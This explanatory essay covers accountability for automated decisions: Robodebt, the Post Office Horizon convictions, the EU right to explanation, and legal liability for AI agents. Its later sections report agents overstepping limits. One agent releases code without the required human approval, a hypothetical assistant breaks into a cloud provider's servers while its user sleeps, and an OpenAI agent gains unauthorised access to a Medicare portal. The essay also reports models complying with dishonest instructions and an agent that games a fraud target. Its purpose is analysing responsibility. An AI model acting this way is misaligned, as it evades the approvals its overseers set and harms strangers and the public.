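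The formula was crude, but the fifth step caused much of the harm. The law required the department to work out what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, and LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* quotes a lawyer who explains that an annual figure cannot establish this. The department therefore had only a suspicion, and it treated a person's failure to respond as proof. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand the documents itself.

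Asking a claimant for evidence is reasonable, because she usually knows more about her income than the government does. But she may have thrown her payslips away, or moved house and never received the request, and neither is evidence that she was overpaid.

Australian judges still disagree about who has to prove welfare debts. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a case about recalculating debts that the government had worked out unlawfully, using a method related to robodebt's. The dissenting judge objected that the majority's ruling would let the benefits agency reassess people after the evidence had been lost, when they could no longer disprove the debts.

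### Who knew about the legal doubts

Two departments shared the work, which made it easier for legal advice to go no further than the department that obtained it. Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In November 2014, before the scheme began, Social Services obtained legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the legal magazine LSJ, the later royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

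The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes how Wilson left the 2014 advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. In a later response, she suggested that Human Services had revised its use of averaging and that Social Services therefore no longer thought the law had to change. The commission found that she knew this was misleading.

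Thompson's problem of many hands arises even if everybody is honest, because each person's contribution is too small to explain the outcome. In the Robodebt case, some answers were missing because officials had withheld them. An inquiry that assumed from the start that it was dealing with many hands might have stopped before finding this out.

Other officials avoided getting a definite legal answer. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that income averaging could not properly support a debt, and the department never asked for a final version. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they have not.

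The scheme also had several forums in Bovens's sense. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The royal commission recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and making sure senior officials see them. Its preface, which APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces, calls the officials' dishonesty disheartening and the failure of the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs to hinder the scheme "equally disheartening".

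### What happened to the Australian officials

In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he said one should usually prefer to explain events by a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. He approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants' lawyers returned to court to allege misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

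In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), another judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation. He said the scheme's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, more than two years before the scheme ended. Because the case settled, no court tried the allegation of misfeasance.

Few individuals have faced serious consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission said the royal commission had already fully explored their conduct, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. It began an investigation in 2025. In its 2026 findings it cleared four of the six, including Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister and later prime minister, according to Monash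 Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could do little about those who had already left. The royal commission had asked for the law to be changed so that former heads of agencies could also face disciplinary findings.

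Bovens's definition of accountability includes both explanation and consequences, and Robodebt suggests that a forum may have to give up some of one to get the other. Investigators who can compel testimony are good at finding out what happened, but prosecutors may not be able to use that testimony.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999, the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If there was less in the till, the Post Office demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many people for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters and others in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them.

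Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, had advised Parliament in 1997 to repeal the rule. It thought the rule caused a lot of trouble for little benefit, because most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data. After the repeal, courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise.

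A defendant could therefore challenge Horizon only by pointing to a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Shortly before the trial, staff of the two companies had discussed a bug that made branch accounts show the wrong figures. According to a note of the discussion, the bug could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Misra's lawyers did not hear about the bug, and she went to prison while pregnant.

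Civil courts could be just as hard on sub-postmasters. Lee Castleton had repeatedly called the Post Office's helpline about losses he could not explain. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed his accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He had no lawyer, lost the case and went bankrupt over legal costs of about £321,000. Like the people who received Robodebt letters, he had to disprove a computer's figure without the evidence he needed.

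In 2019 another High Court judge found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its bugs could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or disclose its problems. Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

The presumption did harm by letting the Post Office win without looking for faults, but it was probably not the main cause of these convictions. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so nobody tested the evidence against them. Others could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about bugs. The old rule was also easier to satisfy than it sounds, since the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. Without disclosure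 of the bugs, a Fujitsu engineer's assurance might well have satisfied that rule.

Nissenbaum had expected organisations to protect themselves by blaming the computer. The Post Office instead insisted that the computer was right and accused its sub-postmasters of theft. Cooper and colleagues describe this reversal as treating the human user as the scapegoat. It resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the sub-postmasters had often made no mistake.

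In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. Courts were still applying it when the consultation closed that April. Any new rule needs limits, because if prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every phone that had sent a text message, trials would take much longer and few would be fairer. The ministry suggested limiting reform to software-generated evidence, which would include the account shortfalls generated by Horizon but not ordinary messages and photographs.

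The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, concluded that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors. By then, more than a decade after Misra had served her sentence, the Metropolitan Police had identified seven suspects but charged nobody. It was waiting for the inquiry's final report. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, had lost her CBE, an official honour.

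### Explaining the model and justifying the decision

Robodebt's formula was simple. If the department had sent everyone a clear description of it, with their own calculation filled in, they would have understood how it had calculated their debts, but the debts would still have been unlawful. Explaining how a model produced its output is different from justifying its use, which means giving reasons why the agency was entitled to act on that output against a particular person.

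A good justification does not always require an explanation of the model. Suppose the caseworker opens a file because of a score that nobody can explain, and finds payslips from a second job that the claimant had hidden. The agency can justify stopping her payment by showing her the payslips and the rule about undeclared wages, because the caseworker used the score only to decide where to look. But if he has nothing except the score, the agency has to show why a score of 87 is good evidence about her.

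In its submission to the royal commission, UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a centre for technology and law, argued that a public body should document which entity made an automated decision and how the decision falls within its legal mandate. It also argued that the burden of proof should lie with that entity. The documentation requirement would have exposed Robodebt quickly, because nobody could have shown how its decisions fell within a legal mandate.

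### The right to an explanation in EU law

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C‑203/22) on what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she might not be able to pay. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but when she asked for it, the agency cited trade secrets and refused to tell her enough.

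The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data about her would have changed the result.

At the benefits office, such an explanation might read, "If your second wage in April had arrived one day later, your score would have been 31." The claimant would see the mistake at once. But an agency could instead tell her that her score would have been lower if she had no job, which is true but useless to her. She needs to know which facts mattered most, not just any fact that would have made a difference.

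The trade-secret objection is a serious one, because a scoring method that took a company years to develop loses some of its value if competitors can copy it, and fraudsters could use a full description of fraud software to avoid detection. The court ruled that the company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

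This is a reasonable compromise when the company has a real secret to protect, but it does not help if the company never recorded which version of its model it used. It also puts a heavy burden on authorities that may have few people able to assess a model. The ruling covers only whether a decision is explained, not whether it is justified. A woman who learns why her credit score was low may still have no right to a phone contract. A benefits claimant is in a stronger position because the agency needs legal grounds to stop her payment.

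### What a decision record needs

An agency can give neither an explanation nor a justification if it did not keep the evidence. It needs to record at least five things when it makes the decision:

- *Inputs*: the data as they stood that day, because an employer may correct its payroll figures later.
- *System version*: the model, its settings and the cut-off, with the name of whoever approved them. Otherwise staff may rerun a claim on newer software, get a score of 31 and wrongly tell the claimant that nothing was ever amiss.
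- *Output*: the score and the main factors behind it.
- *Human action*: what the caseworker opened, what he changed and how long he took.
- *Reasons*: why the agency thought the facts satisfied the legal test.

Software can save the first four automatically at little cost. Reasons are harder to record, because a busy caseworker will write "score 87" or paste in a standard sentence, and a manager who writes them after a complaint will be tempted to invent better ones. The agency should at least ask caseworkers for a reason whenever they confirm or reject a flag. If they have no time to give one, there is a problem with the agency's procedure.

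An agency should keep the record for as long as it can demand the money back, but not forever, because keeping so much personal information has its own dangers. Robodebt reached back to 2010, and people who had thrown away old payslips had to answer a department that claimed to know what they had earned. The royal commission wanted a six-year limit on recovering such debts to be restored.

The royal commission also recommended that agencies explain in plain language how their automated decisions work, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The government has since consulted the public on a legal framework, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Somebody who appeals would still need the record of her own case, because the published rules would only show how the software treats people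 in general.

### The record for one appeal

Suppose the claimant's employer usually pays her on the first of the month and paid her May wage on 30 April because of the holiday. She appeals in June. To answer her, the benefits office would need a record like this:

| Item | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Wages of £640 on 1 April and £640 on 30 April, as received from the payroll feed on 6 May; her declaration of one monthly wage |
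| System version | Version 4.2 of the fraud software, which adds up wages by calendar month; cut-off of 80; both approved by the head of the fraud unit on 3 March |
| Output | 87; main factor: a second wage in April that she had not declared |
| Human action | The caseworker's name; 72 seconds on the file; payroll records not available to him; "confirm" pressed at 14.06 on 7 May |
| Reasons | "Undeclared income", with the regulation that allows a suspension and the evidence it requires |
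| Review | The date of the letter to her, the deadline for an appeal and the name of an official who can restore the payment |

The official who hears the appeal can see from the first row that the second payment was probably the wage for May. One call to the employer would confirm it. He can then tell the claimant that the software counted her wages by payment date, that the caseworker could not see the dates, and that the regulation did not justify stopping her money.

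The ombudsman can use the same record to ask the head of the fraud unit why she approved a version that counted wages by calendar month, and why she expected a caseworker to catch its mistakes in 72 seconds without the payroll records. The agency can also search for everyone else whom version 4.2 flagged for a second wage on 30 April, and restore their payments without waiting for them to appeal.

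## Responsibility for AI agents given a goal

The record of the claimant's suspension shows that a caseworker pressed "confirm". When an AI agent suspends a payment, the record may show no such human action. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its fraud software with an agent, and the head of the fraud unit gives it the goal of cutting overpayments by 10 per cent this quarter. The agent can read payroll data, write to employers and suspend payments. It takes 60,000 steps in three months, and one of them, which no official chose or knew about, stops the claimant's money.

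### What is left for a person to decide

The head of the unit still made decisions, but earlier and in more general terms. She chose the goal and gave the agent its permissions, including permission to suspend payments without asking anyone. She could have set limits, such as a maximum of 50 suspensions a day. She could also have set stopping conditions, which tell an agent when to give up or wait for a person, for example when an employer has not replied. If the claimant asks who stopped her payment and why, a useful answer has to cover these choices.

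In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that an agent's "decision" always comes from objectives, constraints and permissions that people chose. When an agent deletes a company's live database, people gave it the power to delete, designed its training and approved its use. They blame some of the confusion about responsibility on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a failure on its product's "autonomous behaviour" uses the philosophers' meaning to excuse a machine that is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

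It is right to look for responsibility among the people who contributed to a failure, but contributing is not enough for blame. The person who gave the agent the power to delete may have had good reason to believe that it would ask first.

A limit also needs something to enforce it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a real agent that fixed a fault in a company's code. The company required its head of engineering to approve every change, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him.

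### An employee, a tool or an animal

Giving an agent a goal is most like delegating to an employee, who also chooses the steps. Many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But an employee can also answer for herself, by explaining what she did and by losing her job or savings over it, whereas an AI agent has no job or savings to lose. Employers may also escape liability when an employee does something far outside her job. If courts applied that exception to AI agents, companies would be least likely to be held liable for their agents' most outrageous behavior.

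If the agent is a tool, responsibility lies with the people who made it and used it. Singapore's courts took roughly this view of a trading program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA's paper discusses. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's operator argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. The majority of the court judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. It found that he had not known of any mistake and held the trades binding.

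Examining the programmer's state of mind works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but it reveals little when an agent does something the programmer never considered. The dissenting judge asked instead whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen a gross error. This test suits agents better because it doesn't require anyone to have considered the outcome in advance, but it leaves traders less certain which deals will stand.

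Animals act on their own but cannot be held legally responsible, so the law can hold their keepers liable instead. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is generally liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. For other animals, the keeper is liable only if they knew about the trait that made the animal dangerous. A similar rule seems promising for AI agents known to ignore instructions, but it would need to account for differences between agents and animals. An agent can pursue its user's business goals and harm people far away, and its developer can change its behaviour overnight with an update.

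Some members of IMDA's working group liked a related rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a case about water that burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under this rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if he was not negligent. Other members did not want to classify AI agents as dangerous things.

### What people ask machines to do

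An employee may also refuse to do something dishonest. Nils Köbis and colleagues compared people with machines in this respect in research published in *Nature* in 2025. The research included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

Many of the participants saw the result of a die roll and received more money for reporting a higher number. A fair die averages 3.5, so someone who reports a six every time claims about 71 per cent more than an honest person. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

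| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| Set a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

To cheat with rules, participants had to write an instruction such as "if the die shows two, report six". With the scale, they only had to ask for profit, and between a third and a half of them cheated as much as they could.

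The scale openly offered profit as an option, so some participants may have thought the experimenters allowed it, and they could see no victim. Managers in real offices may therefore be honest more often than the 12 to 16 per cent found in the experiment. The decline in honesty from one method to the next is better evidence than that rate, because lying paid the same under each method.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in their own words for a language model or another person. The researchers found only some evidence that people made more dishonest requests of the machine. Human and machine delegates differed more in how often they complied. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, human delegates complied 42 per cent of the time in the die-roll task, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a game about reporting income for tax, humans complied 26 per cent of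 the time and GPT-4 61 per cent. Most human delegates refused even though they could earn a bonus by doing what the other person wanted.

An agency that replaces its clerks with AI agents may therefore lose people who would have refused. But the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Most of the safeguards tested did not work well. The most effective was a sentence in the user's instructions explicitly forbidding cheating in that task, but a user who hopes to profit from cheating is unlikely to write it.

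### Gaining from misconduct nobody ordered

Someone who gives an AI agent a vague goal, rather than an order to cheat, leaves less evidence and can avoid admitting to herself what she is doing. The Max Planck Institute's account mentions a ride-hailing company whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to move elsewhere, which created an artificial shortage and raised fares, and a rental platform whose software allegedly fixed prices unlawfully. Probably nobody told either system to break the rules, but both had loosely defined profit goals.

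Suppose the agent at the benefits agency finds that people who read poorly seldom appeal, and mainly suspends their benefits. Recorded overpayments fall by 10 per cent, and the head of the unit receives a bonus. She did not order or know about the targeting, so the knowledge condition seems to excuse her.

Her excuse is weak if she preferred not to know, and the bonus gave her a reason not to look. If a team of human investigators had met the target in half the expected time, she would probably have asked how they did it. She could have asked for a sample of the agent's suspensions just as easily. She is to blame for accepting the benefit of results she had not checked, even if she is not to blame for each suspension.

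She could not have forbidden every kind of misconduct in advance, because specific bans cover only what somebody has thought of. A better goal would have prevented more of it. If only independently confirmed overpayments had counted towards the 10 per cent, the agent would have gained nothing by suspending people who did not appeal.

### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

A company may also try to avoid responsibility for what its system tells a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and another page on the site gave the correct policy. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the time limit, but Air Canada did not refund the difference.

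In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member said that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The quoted phrase is his, although many accounts, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute it to Air Canada.

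The tribunal member held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that passengers did not have to check one page against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The argument would hardly have worked for a human employee either, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. But the decision does not bind other courts, and it was based on a finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. However, California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

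### An agent that breaks into a server

Moffatt was a customer, so it was easy to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care. IMDA's paper considers a case in which an agent harms strangers. The more than 20 people who discussed that case were mostly lawyers and included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In the example, Company Y offers a personal assistant that can operate a computer. A user, Alice, lets it read a document she keeps with a cloud company, Z, which contains her name, telephone number and card details. She has set a spending limit on the card, and with every task she tells the assistant to ask her before it takes any action that is sensitive or could have serious consequences.

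One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent cannot open the document because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it breaks into Z's servers to get it. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent treats the break-in as a step that needs Alice's approval, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

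The Business Times' column, by the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency, concludes that nobody could have predicted this. That may be true of the exact sequence, but the people involved could each have foreseen part of it:

| | What they could foresee | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, the user | That the agent might buy the wrong thing or mishandle her data | Stay up and watch it, or miss the class |
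| Company Y, which built the agent and offered it to the public | That the agent would meet obstacles while users were asleep | Test it in that situation, and block serious steps until the user approves |
| The developer of the underlying model | That the model sometimes ignores an instruction to ask first | Train it to obey such instructions and avoid illegal acts, and warn Y about remaining failures |

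The paper calls Y the "system provider", but Y is also the closest thing to a deployer here because Alice uses the agent privately.

Alice had already done more than most people would. If she had to watch the agent all night, she would gain little by using it to book the class. Members of the group suggested judging users like her by what a reasonable person without technical training would do. Y's terms of use included a warning that the agent might act unexpectedly and stated that users were responsible for whatever it did. Those terms bind Alice at most, because Z and its other customers never agreed to them.

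Scale also affects what each party can foresee. Suppose one task in 10 million ends in a break-in like this. Alice, who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year, would expect to see one every 10,000 years. Company Y, with a million users like her, would expect about 100 a year, so an event that would be a freak accident for Alice can be routine for the company.

Negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but not how it happened. IMDA's paper gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its owner may not have foreseen theft, but he could foresee that people might lose money, which may be enough to make him liable. For Alice's agent, the result depends on how a court describes the harm. "Leaking personal data" is foreseeable from an assistant that handles personal data, but "identity theft among strangers after an attack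 on a cloud company" sounds remote.

Some members of the group thought unpredictability was itself foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows that agents do unexpected things. This is a good answer to Matthias's premise that developers cannot foresee what learning machines will do, but it goes too far if it makes a company liable for every possible harm. Others wanted to keep foreseeability limited to a defined type of harm.

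Z's customers would face two further problems in court. They would have to show that their relationship with Y was close enough for Y to owe them a duty, and judges are reluctant to impose a duty owed to everyone. They would also have to prove what caused the break-in. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions from Alice would have made no difference, but a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its output. The rest of the evidence is in training data and system logs that the customers cannot see.

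The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. In that case, the customers would bear their own losses under negligence law. Members disagreed about whether somebody should have to pay regardless of fault.

On the facts given, though, Y has the most to explain. An outage at midnight with the user asleep is an ordinary situation for a personal assistant. Y could have built the agent to treat no answer from the user as a refusal, and Alice would have lost a place in a class. If Y let the model decide when to ask, nothing enforced Alice's instruction.

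### The Medicare portal in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did something similar on a real government website. Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi* reports that the agent was looking for information about medical spending during an internal evaluation. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, operates the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

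Because the harm was small and nobody disputed whose agent it was, the incident is a fairly pure test of accountability. Most of the following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents later tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access, and nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
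| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the problem and tell Australia's cyber security agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The public learns of it from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese |

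OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing old agent runs after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. The Australian government had not detected it, and Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Services Australia told the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, shortly before it told Albanese's office.

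The email came 84 days after the access, and OpenAI had known about the access for at least 29 of those days. The company said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. Wanting to be accurate is reasonable, but the email had only five paragraphs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia was slow too. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

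OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", but Albanese had not accused the company of attacking Medicare on purpose. People at OpenAI had chosen to run an agent without the usual safeguards on the company's public models and to let it use the internet, and apparently nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. A full account would include who approved those choices and what they expected to happen.

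Parliament's account of the incident came largely from the government. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which showed that both the government and OpenAI had delayed. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report such intrusions. No such law exists yet, so companies decide for themselves whether to disclose intrusions.

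OpenAI gave an explanation and the government questioned it, as in Bovens's definition, but the consequences were mostly for the future. In September, officials considered whether to refer the matter to the police. A rapid review led by the prime minister's department produced 18 recommendations in November. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that they include deadlines for reporting incidents and a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that develop a model that does harm and do not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government accepted the recommendations but promised only to consider reforming criminal law. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can test models and impose penalties.

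A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between when OpenAI found out and when Australia did. It would not have shortened the 55 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. The proposed crime might reduce delays of that kind, if courts decide that reasonable steps include checking an agent's actions soon after it takes them.

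## Rules that settle in advance who answers

Under Australia's proposed crime of "failure to prevent", AI companies would know before an accident what they will have to answer for. Other legislators already have similar rules for AI, cars and banks. Some rules make careless people pay for the harm they cause, and others make manufacturers pay for defective products even if nobody was careless. A statute can also move responsibility from a user to a company, or require a company to name the manager responsible for each part of its work.

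An invented crash shows how these rules differ. Ruth's car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while she reads the news on its built-in screen, as the manufacturer told her she could. A van has broken down ahead, and a mechanic is standing beside it. The car detects the van late and sounds an alarm for Ruth to take over, but does not slow down. Three seconds later it hits the van, and the mechanic loses a leg.

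At that speed the car covers 94 metres in three seconds. Britain's Highway Code gives 96 metres as the typical stopping distance at 70 miles an hour for a driver who is already watching the road. Ruth first had to look up and work out what was wrong, so she could not have stopped in time. With ten seconds she would have had 313 metres.

If each rule applied to this crash, it would work as follows:

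| Rule | Who answers | What somebody must prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault (California) | Whoever was careless | Lack of ordinary care, which caused the injury | Who bears the loss if everyone was careful |
| Strict liability (EU) | The manufacturer | A defect in the car, which caused the injury | Who chose the design, and why |
| Transfer by statute (Britain) | The authorised company, in place of Ruth | That the car did something that would be an offence for a driver | Whether anyone deserves punishment for the crash |
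| Named manager (British finance) | The manager responsible for that area | That the company broke a rule and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | How the mechanic gets paid |

### Fault, and an excuse that California has barred

California normally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the Legislature's analysis of AB 316 (2025). The mechanic could sue Ruth, the manufacturer or both. Ruth has a good defence, because she was using the car as instructed and had no time to stop it.

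To win against the manufacturer, the mechanic has to identify something it should have done differently. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for this. A precaution is one that a careful person would take if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a better sensor would have detected the van ten seconds away, and would prevent one crash like this for every 50,000 cars. If each crash costs $2 million, the sensor is worth $2,000,000 / 50,000 = $40 a car. If the sensor costs $100, the company was not negligent by this test when it left it out. But reprogramming the car to brake while it waits for an answer might cost only 50 cents a car, so the mechanic's lawyer should argue that the car should have braked. To make that argument, she needs to know that the car kept its speed, which may be recorded only in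 the company's data.

The company might also say that it never told the car to keep its speed, and that the car learned to do so by itself. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which AB 316 added, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that the system autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

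AB 316 is narrow because defendants can still offer evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. If the company tested the car thoroughly and had no reason to expect this behaviour, it may still win. AB 316 therefore stops a company from blaming its product, as Air Canada in effect tried to do with its chatbot, but it does not close the responsibility gap Matthias described. A learning system can still cause harm that no careful person would have foreseen, and the mechanic then gets no compensation for his leg.

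The bar also applies to Ruth, because she used the system. She cannot defend herself by saying that the car did it on its own. She can use the better defence that the company designed a car that gave her three seconds.

### Paying without fault

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the mechanic would not have to show that anyone was careless, because manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The directive replaces one from 1985 and settles an old argument about whether software is a product. According to DataGuidance (2024), its recitals count developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers.

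The mechanic still has to prove that the car was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his injury. This can be nearly as hard as proving negligence if the reason for the late warning is somewhere in a neural network. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It also lets them presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including, as Bauer notes, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

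Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can remove it. Where the defence remains, it may mean that nobody pays for a learning system's most surprising failures.

In the ordinary case, liability without fault gives companies a reason to test their products, because a company whose products cause less harm pays less. The Business Times column about AI agents argues otherwise, on the grounds that a careful company faces the same liability as a careless one. But if each crash costs £1 million, a manufacturer whose cars cause ten crashes a year pays £10 million, and one whose cars cause 100 pays £100 million. The careful company saves £90 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing. The column's objection is stronger if an insurer charges both companies the same premium, or if the careless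 company has only £5 million and would go bankrupt after five crashes.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so a claim about an older car would come under the older rules. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many were late. Reed Smith (2026) reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had drafts. Baird (2026) listed seven more that had not published a draft, including France, Austria and Ireland. A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if the mechanic lives in a country that misses the deadline, he may have to rely on its old law.

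The directive would not help the benefits claimant. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but a suspended payment is a purely financial loss. It also applies to those who make and supply products, so it does not cover an agency that uses a sound product badly.

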